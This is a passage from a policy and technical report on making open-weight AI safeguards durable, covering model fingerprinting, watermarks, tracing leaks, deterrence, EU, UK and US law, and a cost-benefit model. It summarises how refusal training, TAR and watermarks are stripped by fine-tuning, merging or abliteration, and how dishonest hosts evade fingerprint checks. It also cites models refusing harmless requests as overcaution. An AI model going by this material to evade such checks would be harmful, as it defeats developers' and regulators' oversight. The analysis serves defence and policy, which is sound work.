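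The researchers tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Using 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true parent–child relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts uncovered more true relationships but also picked up more chance resemblances. The results also depended on which unrelated models were used for comparison. With only four, the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55% in one set of tests.

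Those figures assume the operator isn't trying to fool the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also works from the suspect's text replies, assumes the operator may know how the test works but doesn't know which questions it will use.

### Planting fingerprints

Before releasing a model, a developer can plant a fingerprint in it by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with little loss in its general test scores. Their fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning better than earlier designs did.

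One reason to plant so many is to avoid false matches. The method chooses each answer at random from $k$ sensible but uncommon possibilities, so an unrelated model should give the chosen answer at most $1/k$ of the time. If an inspector asks $M$ questions and claims the model when more than $m$ answers match, the probability of a false claim is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right).$$

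Suppose $k$ is 3 and the inspector requires more than 60% of the answers to match. The chance of a false claim is then at most about 6% with 20 questions, and less than one in a million with 100.

The other reason is that an inspector can run out of fingerprints. Once an inspector has used one to prove ownership, other operators may learn of it and block it, so Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, each fingerprint works only once. If each test used 100 fingerprints, 24,576 would last for 245 tests.

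### Watermarking the text

Fingerprints help only if the inspector can query the model. An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's text that can be detected from the text alone. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two groups, and the model uses words from one group slightly more often. A program with the key then checks whether a text contains more of those words than expected. The developer of a closed model can build the watermark into the software that picks each word. Users of an open-weight model can replace that software, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights.

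Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested how well such habits last in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025). They gave the detector 200-token passages and set it to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. For the scheme just described, it caught 99% of passages from the unaltered watermarked model and almost as many after compression. After ordinary fine-tuning on web text, it caught 35% at 500 steps and 22% at 2,500. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage, with the detector catching 75% at 500 steps and 55% at 2,500.

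Watermarks also weaken when people merge models by blending their weights, often to combine skills. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) borrowed TAR's idea of simulating the damage during training. At each step they temporarily blended the model with its unmarked original and trained it so that the blend would keep the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

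A faded watermark is little help in judging a single message, but it may still identify a service that runs the watermarked model. Suppose an inspector collects 100 passages from a company's chatbot and the detector flags 22 of them, when it would flag about five from an unmarked model. If the errors are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### A different mark for each recipient

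None of these methods identifies a person if everyone downloads the same file. In a gated release, where the developer approves each recipient, the developer can put different fingerprints in every copy and trace a leaked copy to its original recipient.

Mistral, a French AI company, could have used this in 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Nasery, Contente and colleagues recount in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) that Miqu was an internal model shared privately for early access. Zhu and colleagues' test confirms that Miqu descends from Llama 2, but it does not show who leaked it.

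Recipients can try to avoid identification by comparing their copies to find the differences. The usual remedy is to put some of the same marks in several copies, so that the shared marks still identify the group. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints, which requires at least $N(N-1)$ fingerprints for $N$ recipients. For 100 recipients, that is 9,900 in total and 198 in each copy.

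Film distributors have the same problem with copies they send out before a release. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) applies codes designed to solve it. A code counts as secure only if colluders have a negligible chance of escaping accusation or getting an innocent user accused. That standard is hard to meet with simpler marks. *DeepMarks* (2018), an early system for marking weights, identified three colluders among 30 users. But the paper warns that one simple kind of mark weakens when users combine copies, and can then both miss colluders and implicate innocent users.

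Even a perfect mark identifies only the original recipient, which may be a university with hundreds of staff or the victim of a theft. If that copy leaks, everyone else downloads it with the same mark, so the mark can't be used to trace their misuse. This method therefore suits a staged release to a few trusted groups rather than a public release.

### How durable the mark has to be

A mark has to survive whatever the tamperer does to remove the safeguard, as well as any attempt to erase the mark itself. The published results vary enormously:

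| What has to last | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Harmful fine-tuning | Usually fails within dozens of steps |
| Safeguards added after pretraining | Attacks by outside testers | The best last several hundred steps |
| Filtering of pretraining data | About 300 million tokens of biology text | Held in its developers' tests, but the cause is in dispute |
| Output watermark | 500 and 2,500 steps on web text | Detection falls from 99% to 35% and 22% |
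| Resemblance between weights | 750 billion tokens of further training | Still detected |

Output watermarks fade over roughly as many training steps as the best add-on safeguards withstand. The resemblance between weights, which the descent test relies on, is far more durable. It survived training on about 2,500 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their 10,000-step attack. That comparison favors the descent test, though, because the people who did the extra training were trying to improve the model's mathematics and had no interest in hiding its origin.

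Deliberate evasion is a much harder test. Nasery and colleagues found that a dishonest host could evade most or all of the checks in ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful.

Marks do have one advantage over safeguards. Someone who strips a safeguard can confirm it is gone by asking the model a dangerous question, but they can't be sure they have erased a secret mark without the key. Many won't try to erase it, since the model already does what they want once the safeguard is gone. The advantage shrinks if one careful person posts a copy with both removed.

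### When detection deters

Detecting tampering after the fact prevents harm mainly by making people afraid of the consequences. If $d$ is the chance that somebody detects the tampering, $a$ the chance of then attributing it to a person or company, and $P$ the penalty, the expected penalty is

$$d \times a \times P.$$

Suppose the penalty is $100,000 and each of the following would gain $5,000 from altering a model. The probabilities are only illustrations.

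| Who alters the model | Chance of detection | Chance of attribution | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells access to it | 90% | 95% | $85,500 |
| An anonymous person who publishes it | 90% | 2% | $1,800 |
| Someone who uses it only at home | 0.1% | 50% | $50 |

Only the company has a reason to stop. A flawless descent test would raise the anonymous publisher's expected penalty only from $1,800 to $2,000, because the obstacle is identifying the publisher. Even if the penalty were ten times as large, the home user's expected penalty would rise only to $500.

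The formula is also too simple. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, so a rare but enormous fine probably deters less than the formula implies. Neither may deter someone prepared to die in an attack. Penalties also come after the harm, which is tolerable when a court can order a fraudster to repay the victims but not when the harm is an epidemic.

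Home use is so unlikely to be detected because outsiders can't inspect an altered model on a private computer. If its owner sends a threatening message, a working watermark might show that gpt-oss-120b wrote it, but too many people have that model for this to narrow the search much. Once police have a suspect and can examine the person's computer, a descent test might help prove the case, but it wouldn't help them find the suspect.

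Public models are different because their makers want people to find them. In 2024, developers released a model called Llama3-V without crediting the Chinese model it came from. Outsiders used fingerprinting to expose the connection, and the model was soon taken down. Although that dispute was about credit, the same methods could expose a company that sells an altered model as its own work.

Hosting sites could check uploads in the same way. Casper and colleagues say that mapping every relationship on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons and isn't practical with current methods, but that comparing two models takes little compute. A site that wants to protect a few dozen dangerous models would only need to compare uploads with those models. More than 100,000 new models arrive each month, according to Horwitz and colleagues, but a model's design would often narrow its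 possible parents to a handful.

For now, sites could find many altered models without testing them, because publishers label them "abliterated" or "uncensored" to attract users. Tests of a model's origin would become important if a rule gave publishers a reason to stop using those labels. Developers don't seem to be preparing for that. None of the 16 technical reports that Casper and colleagues surveyed mentions any method for tracing a model's origin as a safety measure.

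### False accusations

A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if few of the models tested descend from a protected one. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 models uploaded in a month secretly descend from a protected model. A test that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 850 models correctly and 990 wrongly. Nikolić and colleagues note that a wrong result could lead a company to start legal action or retrain a model needlessly. They also point out that two medical models developed separately may give similar answers because they cover the same subject.

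The best reply is to use tests based on a model's answers only to decide which models to investigate, then require the operator to show the weights to an independent examiner. Tests on weights allow a much stricter standard of proof. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. The lowest score across all tests of these two models was 0.027, which the usual 5% threshold would have wrongly counted as a match. But their second test gave every related pair a score below $10^{-307}$. An examiner could therefore require a score below one in a billion and still catch every related pair among the models they tested.

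Someone could also fake evidence. Anyone can use a watermarked open model to write something vile, so the watermark doesn't show that the developer or any particular user was responsible. A developer might falsely claim that a rival's model is its own. Chain & Hash is designed to prevent this by making it computationally infeasible to invent matching fingerprints afterwards. If each recipient's copy has its own mark, a dishonest developer could leak a customer's copy and blame the customer. An independent body could reduce that risk by making the marked copies and keeping the records itself.

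### Anonymity

Unlike a mark that is the same in every copy, a mark unique to each recipient reveals something about who is using the model. If that mark appears in ordinary text, it could link everything a journalist or dissident writes with the model to their name.

Developers can avoid much of this by putting the recipient's mark only in the answers to secret questions, so that ordinary text doesn't contain it. Recipients still have to identify themselves to get the model. An outside organisation could hold the names and release them only on a court order, but someone could steal its records, and requiring a court order gives little protection to people whose government controls the courts.

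Losing anonymity is easier to justify for a few dozen laboratories testing an unusually dangerous model than for everyone who wants to download one. Marking everyone's copy would probably also be impractical. With a million recipients, the Chain & Hash rule would require about 2 million fingerprints in each copy, roughly 80 times as many as Nasery, Hayase and colleagues managed to plant.

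## Should removing safeguards be unlawful, and how strong must they be for that?

The expected penalties in the last section assumed that a court has an offence to punish, but for most altered models it doesn't. No American, EU or British law appears to forbid removing a safeguard as such, though new laws on sexual images come close. If legislators wanted to forbid it, safeguards could be much weaker than the other goals require. Even safeguards that are easy to remove on purpose would be enough, as long as they were hard to lose by accident.

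### Four acts a rule could cover

A bright line is a rule that prohibits an identifiable act without weighing each case. For example, a driver who runs a red light on an empty road breaks the law even though nobody is in danger. Under a rule to "drive carefully", that driver might be acquitted, but people would often have to guess what the rule required. Bright lines are easy to follow and enforce, but they prohibit some harmless acts and fail to cover some harmful ones.

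Legislators could forbid removing a safeguard, publishing the altered model, selling access to it, or using it to cause harm. Most harmful uses, such as fraud, are already crimes regardless of which model is used. A ban on removing safeguards would apply earliest and catch the largest number of innocent people, including a researcher who removes one on her own computer to measure how easily it can be done. Publishing is more serious than removal because nobody can reverse it and it supplies the altered model to people who couldn't have removed the safeguard themselves. Selling access is easier to regulate, since the seller runs the model and can turn customers away.

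A ban only on removing safeguards would miss the Hugging Face accounts that repackage and publish altered models without having removed anything themselves. It would also miss someone who teaches a base checkpoint to follow harmless instructions, which may produce a model that rarely refuses even though no safeguard was removed.

### Licences and copyright law

Some developers forbid removing safeguards in their licences. Meta's acceptable use policy for its recent Llama models, for example, bars users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Other developers allow almost any modification. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, neither of which forbids removing safeguards. To enforce a licence that does, the developer has to find the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

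Section 1201 of US copyright law (title 17 of the US Code), as summarised by the U.S. Copyright Office, forbids people, with some exceptions, to bypass technology that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The technology doesn't have to be strong to qualify. In 2000 a federal court in New York applied the section to DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, and rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to count, even though a teenager could break it. So there is a precedent for basing a legal rule on weak protection.

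Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act probably doesn't cover model safeguards. It restricts bypassing controls on access to copyrighted works, but a refusal limits what the model tells its user, and the developer of an open-weight model has already given everyone access to the weights.

In 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a related request from researchers, who wanted an exemption to test AI systems for biased and otherwise harmful outputs. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official explained that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, because the Office had made clear that tricking a model with manipulative prompts doesn't by itself violate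 section 1201.

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Copyright Office also thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms. That reasoning fits hosted models better than downloaded ones, so it doesn't settle whether editing weights could count as circumvention. NTIA has complained that the meaning of "technological protection measure" is ambiguous, which leaves a little more room to argue the question.

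### When a modifier takes on duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

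Tampering takes far less computing than the threshold. The 10,000-step attack on filtered models used about 1/1,800 as much computing as pretraining, or 1/600 of the threshold, and abliteration needs even less. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A prosecutor could reply that stripping the safeguards from a powerful model greatly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The one-third test is only indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling. But the Commission wants those who make large modifications to take on new duties partly because the original provider can't foresee how the changes will affect the risk. Any developer who publishes weights today can foresee that somebody will strip the safeguards, which is a reason to leave the duty with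 the developer.

The guidelines may also discourage developers from forbidding removal in their licences. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, provided that the licence lets anyone modify them freely. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict how people *use* a model in dangerous fields. A term against removing safeguards restricts how people *modify* it, so a developer who adds one might lose the exemption. (Models that pose a systemic risk don't qualify for it anyway.)

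### The new European bans on sexual images

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

They cover systems intended for that purpose. They also cover other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Durability then becomes a legal question, because somebody must decide how much work makes a modification significant. If an image model's refusals can be removed with two lines of instructions and a court considers that insignificant, releasing the model may be unlawful. If the court considers any change to the weights significant,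 even very weak refusal training could be enough to make the release lawful.

The regulation's introductory notes list refusal training and cleaning the training data among the possible precautions. They treat precautions as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. After somebody reports a way around the precautions, the developer has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the notes specifically mention open-source releases. A developer therefore doesn't seem to have to recall its weights if that is impossible.

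A user who circumvents a safeguard violates the bans only by using the system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's duties on users also exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a home user would normally be subject to national criminal law instead.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but calls the bans rushed. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits.

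### The British offences

Britain has gone further with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, under which it is a crime to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would think the accused was doing that. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images of someone without consent. That could make the strength of a developer's safeguard relevant in court, though the makers of ordinary image models should rarely need the defence.

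The Act's offence on child abuse images is broader. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool "made or adapted" for creating them. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence if they didn't know what they had and had no cause to suspect it. At the end of July 2026, neither this offence nor the Scottish version, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, had come into force.

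Parliament was responding to a trade in altered models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the altered models. It cites a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. The images were already illegal, but the models weren't. The factsheet also says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, and ministers can let approved organisations hold such models for testing.

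Both offences depend on what a tool is for, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the model ever had a safeguard. Someone who builds an abuse-image model from a base checkpoint is as guilty as someone who removes the safeguards from a protected one, and a security researcher who removes the safeguards from a text model commits neither offence. This is a better design than a ban on removal when legislators can name the purpose precisely. It works less well for general text models, because the same model can help someone write a novel or make a nerve agent.

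### American bills

Congress has so far legislated against harmful images, regardless of the tool used to make them. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. In April 2026, WXXI News reports, House members watched a demonstration of abliterated models, and Representative Andy Ogles said he was frightened by how readily available the models were.

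The bills now before Congress mostly concern developers:

- Under a bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A company can do that on its own servers, but not on other people's computers.
- Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws.
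- A House draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop models but leave them free to regulate use, as CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* explains. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the length of the freeze at three years.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent systems and require government permission to distribute certain advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison, including for some people outside the companies. The bill is in committee.

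The Sanders bill could apply to someone who publishes an altered model, but only if the model is advanced enough. It is unclear whether abliteration counts as developing a model or using one. Under the House draft, a state might have no power to forbid it in the first case and full power in the second.

California came closest to a state rule with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published by From the New World, proposed a federal law to block such bills, which it called de facto bans on open research and publishing. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

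| Rule or claim | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence on intimate-image generators | In force | Making, adapting or supplying the tool |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Enacted, not in force at the end of July 2026 | The same acts, plus possession |
| EU bans on systems that make such images | Enacted, apply from 2 December 2026 | Putting the system on the market, or using it to make them |
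| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Enacted | Publishing the images |
| Senate and House bills | Proposed | Mostly developers' duties |
| Section 1201 forbids removing model safeguards | Argued, and doubtful | Removal |
| Negligence law requires durable safeguards | Argued | Releasing a model without them |

### Could a developer be negligent?

In the last claim in the table, Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer may fail to take reasonable care if malicious people can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. Negligence law sets no fixed threshold for reasonable care. A court asks whether a reasonable developer would have done more.

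American judges sometimes frame that question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its burden $B$ is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If it lowers the probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the developer should take it when

$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L.$$

Filtering the training data took at most 0.83% as much computing as training the model. For a model that cost $10 million to train, that would be at most $83,000. The filter would be worth that cost if it lowered the probability of a $1 billion disaster by just one in 12,000. On those figures, a developer who skipped it would look careless.

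However, the burden also includes what honest users lose, which is substantial for TAR and uncertain for filtering. The safeguard may also hardly reduce the probability of harm if attackers can switch to an equally capable unprotected model. Victims would face the same difficulty in proving that the missing safeguard caused their injury, because the developer could answer that the attacker would have used another model. The negligence argument is therefore strongest against a developer who releases a leading model without a proven safeguard that imposes little burden. No safeguard has yet been proven on a leading model, so Tamirisa and colleagues' claim is better as a warning about future lawsuits than as a description of current law.

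### Why accidents matter more than attacks

A ban on removing safeguards has to distinguish people who strip one deliberately from people who lose it while doing something else. If ordinary use never destroys the safeguard, its absence is good evidence of intent. A paper seal on a medicine bottle works this way because it doesn't tear by itself, even though anyone can tear it.

Let $s$ be the share of modified models whose makers stripped the safeguard on purpose, and $g$ the share of the remaining models that lost it by accident. If an inspector finds a model without its safeguard, the probability that somebody removed it deliberately is

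$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 modified models, 50 of which had their safeguards removed on purpose. If 20% of the other 950 lost their safeguards by accident, the inspector will find 190 accidental cases alongside the 50 deliberate ones, and only 21% of the suspects will be guilty. That share rises to 84% if the accident rate is 1%, and to 98% if it is 0.1%. It doesn't depend on how much deliberate removal costs, so a ban on removing safeguards could work for a safeguard that costs $1 to remove and fail for one that costs $10,000, if ordinary customers keep breaking the more expensive one by accident.

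Ordinary refusal training doesn't reliably meet this standard. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning chat models on common, harmless datasets weakened their refusals. The damage was milder than from training on harmful examples, but people fine-tuning a model this way might not notice it. Casper and colleagues still listed the problem among the risks of open-weight models in 2026.

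Safeguards built to resist attackers can fail in this way too. Circuit breaking failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, though filtering survived the same test. Qi and colleagues undid TAR with harmless biology text, so a company building a tool for biology students might undo it without meaning to.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data creates a different problem for the law. To undo it, someone has to train the model on the missing subject, and a vaccine laboratory would do that deliberately and for a good reason. Training a model on virology therefore doesn't show that the laboratory wanted a weapon. A rule would have to define the dangerous material narrowly enough to exclude ordinary virology, or allow the training and restrict who can have the resulting model.

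Nobody appears to have measured how often published models lose their safeguards by accident, so the rates above are only illustrations. But prosecutors would rarely have to rely on a missing safeguard as their only evidence. Abliteration is a targeted edit that doesn't happen during ordinary fine-tuning, many publishers put "uncensored" in the model's name, and a person's training data would show what they were trying to do.

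Legislators could also make the accident rate matter less by requiring companies to test their models. A company that fine-tunes a model for customers can give it a few hundred dangerous requests afterwards, and repair or withdraw it if it complies. Skipping this test would be careless, and publishing a model despite seeing it fail would be a deliberate choice. Legislators would still have to define how much loss counts, because refusals can weaken gradually. A rule that applied only to near-total losses, like the one Anthropic's researchers caused when they abliterated GLM-5.3, would exempt most people whose models' refusals had only weakened.

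### Who a ban would hurt

Many people have good reasons to remove safeguards. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that altered models are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Much of the evidence about durability comes from researchers who broke safeguards and published the results.

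A research exemption would help, though somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Anthropic would surely qualify, but an independent tester without a university post might not, even though independent testers are the most likely to embarrass a large developer.

Ordinary users may also remove safeguards because models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's request for help with a murder scene. A ban would legally require these users to put up with a developer's overcautious training.

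Safeguards are also hard to define without letting developers decide what people may read. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to discuss them. If a safeguard is anything a developer trained a model to refuse, Perplexity removed one. A workable law would have to cover only refusals related to listed dangers, such as biological weapons.

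In the United States, a ban on publishing altered weights would face a free-speech challenge. The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026) criticizes a Senate bill on chatbots because it would interfere with developers' editorial decisions and with people's right to receive lawful information. Both objections could apply to a ban on altered models, but they might not succeed. In the DeCSS case, the appeal court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld the ban on distributing the program because of what the program did. EU legislators expected a similar objection to their image bans and defended the bans as closely tailored, since they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people and require only reasonable precautions.

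The DeCSS case is less encouraging about enforcement. The studios won in New York, but copies of the program spread worldwide, and a Norwegian court acquitted a young man who had helped write it. Altered models would cross borders as easily. Britain's offences can apply to British people and companies acting abroad, but they don't stop a foreign publisher from posting a file that people in Britain can download.

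### Weidmann's argument about power

Weidmann, who wrote the free abliteration tool, objects to the whole idea. He told NPR that there is "too much power in AI", and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". He is working to keep his tool available even if hosting sites take altered models down.

He is right that safeguards don't bind everyone equally. OpenAI had a version of o3 without refusals for its own tests, and governments can presumably get what they need. A general ban on removal, with exemptions for large laboratories and the police, would write that inequality into law. It would also give a few companies legal backing for their views on what a model should discuss, which is troubling even if their views are sensible today.

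Weidmann has a good case against a law that forbids removing any safeguard, but hardly any case against one limited to safeguards on weapons of mass destruction or child abuse images. Citizens can hold a government to account without a model that helps them enhance a virus, and spreading that ability widely would help terrorists more than democracy. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because small organisations need offensive knowledge to test their own defences and would suffer if only large ones had it.

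### A shared norm, and duties on sellers and hosts

Supporters of a norm against removing safeguards can accept that many people would ignore it, because it would still affect people who care about their jobs and reputations. If professional bodies agreed that nobody should publish a model with restored weapons knowledge, a university could discipline a researcher who published one, and a cloud company could close the researcher's account. At present, someone can publish such a model and call it a contribution to openness. The norm would also give companies a definite requirement to set for their suppliers. *Intelligence Alert*, from the American law firm Akerman, warns clients that their vendors may rely on open-weight models, in which safety training is "a removable feature, not a structural property".

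Sellers are the easiest people to regulate. The Combating Terrorism Center argues that legal obligations should extend along the supply chain to companies that run models for customers. These companies control their own servers, so they can screen requests even when the model no longer has safeguards. A law could require them to block help with mass-casualty weapons, keep records and verify the identities of their riskiest customers, while leaving them free to serve novelists and security testers. Their intent would seldom be in doubt. Wright reports, for example, that the startup Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Such a law would work equally well even if the original safeguard took only five minutes to remove.

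Hosting sites need a more lenient rule because they can't inspect every upload. Under Britain's image offences, a host isn't guilty of storing a forbidden tool if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Extending this rule to text models would be reasonable for a short list of dangers, provided that uploaders could appeal. Without such a list, a site that feared prosecution would probably delete anything labelled "uncensored", including thousands of models whose users only wanted less moralizing.

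## How could a developer or regulator set a target for one model?

To set a target, a developer or regulator has to estimate how much harm a safeguard would prevent and weigh that against its drawbacks. Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks but very little of the benefit, so any target set today depends heavily on assumptions. Writing those assumptions down still helps, because only a few are likely to change the decision.

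### What a safeguard costs

Computing is the easiest of a safeguard's costs to measure. O'Brien and colleagues' most demanding filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model, which would be $415,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train. TAR's developers simulated 750 attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps in total, to protect a model in one weapons-related subject.

The loss of capability varies much more. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by 7 to 13 points, while strict filtering lowered general test scores by less than a point. A developer who paid for a more careful filter could probably also keep more harmless documents.

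Some customers may also find the model harder to adapt. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by companies across the industry, lists the freedom to adapt models among the main benefits of open weights. A safeguard that slows all fine-tuning would reduce that benefit. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote an unfiltered model to learn more slowly, it typically needed 80% more steps to reach the same score. They measured this on biology questions, so a company teaching a model legal drafting might see a different slowdown or none.

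Safety researchers also need to alter models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting outsiders study a model close to the most advanced ones. A safeguard that stops attackers from changing a model's internal workings could hinder some of that research.

The biggest downside of a safeguard may be the false confidence it creates. A developer who trusts the safeguard may publish a model it would otherwise have kept private. If the safeguard then fails, the public would have been safer without it.

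### The benefit rule

A safeguard's benefit is the harm it prevents, added up over everyone who might misuse the model:

$$\text{Benefit} = \sum_g n_g \times (p_g - p'_g) \times H_g$$

For each group $g$ that can't afford to break the safeguard, $n_g$ is the number of times it tries to cause harm during the protection period, and $H_g$ is the harm from a successful attempt. The chance of success is $p_g$ with the unlocked model and $p'_g$ with the best alternative the group can afford. Blocking help that people could easily get elsewhere therefore doesn't count as a benefit. The count of attempts stops when the recovery cost falls within the group's budget, when somebody posts a restored copy, or when an equally capable unprotected model appears, whichever comes first.

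The safeguard is worth having if this benefit exceeds its cost and no other measure would prevent more harm for the same money. A developer and a regulator can apply this rule to the same model and disagree, because most of the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that tamper-resistant methods may go unused unless developers get better incentives to adopt them.

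Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a similar formula that also allows for how long people keep trying. They calculate the yearly risk as

$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the average damage from a success. The chance of success for someone who spends time $t$ on the attempt is $p(t)$, and $f(t)$ describes how common it is to spend that long. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

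Clymer and colleagues assume that a safeguard reduces risk by making attempts take longer. If an attempt would take 40 hours with an unprotected model and getting round the safeguard takes another 100, a person needs 140 hours to have the same chance of success, and some people will give up before then. Clymer and colleagues had closed models in mind, where the extra time grows with the number of harmful requests. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads a copy in which the safeguard has already been undone avoids nearly all of the 100 hours.

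### A worked example

Imagine an open-weight model that cost $50 million to train and whose developer has tried to withhold dangerous biology. Every figure in this table is an assumption:

| Group | Budget for breaking the safeguard | Attempts a year | Chance of success with the unlocked model | Chance with the best alternative | Harm from a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | $500 | 60 | 0.03% | 0.02% | $100 million |
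| Small groups | $20,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.2% | $1 billion |
| Funded organisations | $500,000 | 0.5 | 3% | 2% | $10 billion |

The budgets fall into the lowest three of the five attacker spending bands proposed in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026): under $1,000, $1,000 to $50,000, and $50,000 to $1 million. Each group is 1.5 times as likely to succeed with the model as without it, slightly more than the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for novices at a typical laboratory task.

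Assume also that an unprotected equal appears after four months and that breaking the safeguard gets cheaper by a factor of 4.2 a year. If the safeguard keeps all three groups out for those four months, the benefit is

$$(20 \times 0.01\% \times \$100\text{m}) + (2 \times 0.1\% \times \$1\text{bn}) + (\tfrac{1}{6} \times 1\% \times \$10\text{bn}) \approx \$18.9\text{m}.$$

Funded organisations account for $16.7 million of this, small groups for $2 million and individuals for only $200,000.

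Somebody might also post a restored copy at once, which would eliminate the benefit. The assumed chance that nobody does so during the four months is 50% if the safeguard costs $10,000 to break and 90% if it costs $1 million. The costs in the last column are also assumed. They cover filtering, outside testing and losses to honest users, and are higher for the stronger safeguard because it is more expensive to test.

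| Recovery cost | Groups kept out | Benefit if nobody posts a copy | Expected benefit | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | None | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| $10,000 | Individuals | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 million | All three | $18.9 million | $17 million | $2 million |

On these assumptions, only the most durable safeguard is worth having. Raising the recovery cost 50-fold, from $200 to $10,000, prevents very little harm because the people it stops were unlikely to succeed anyway.

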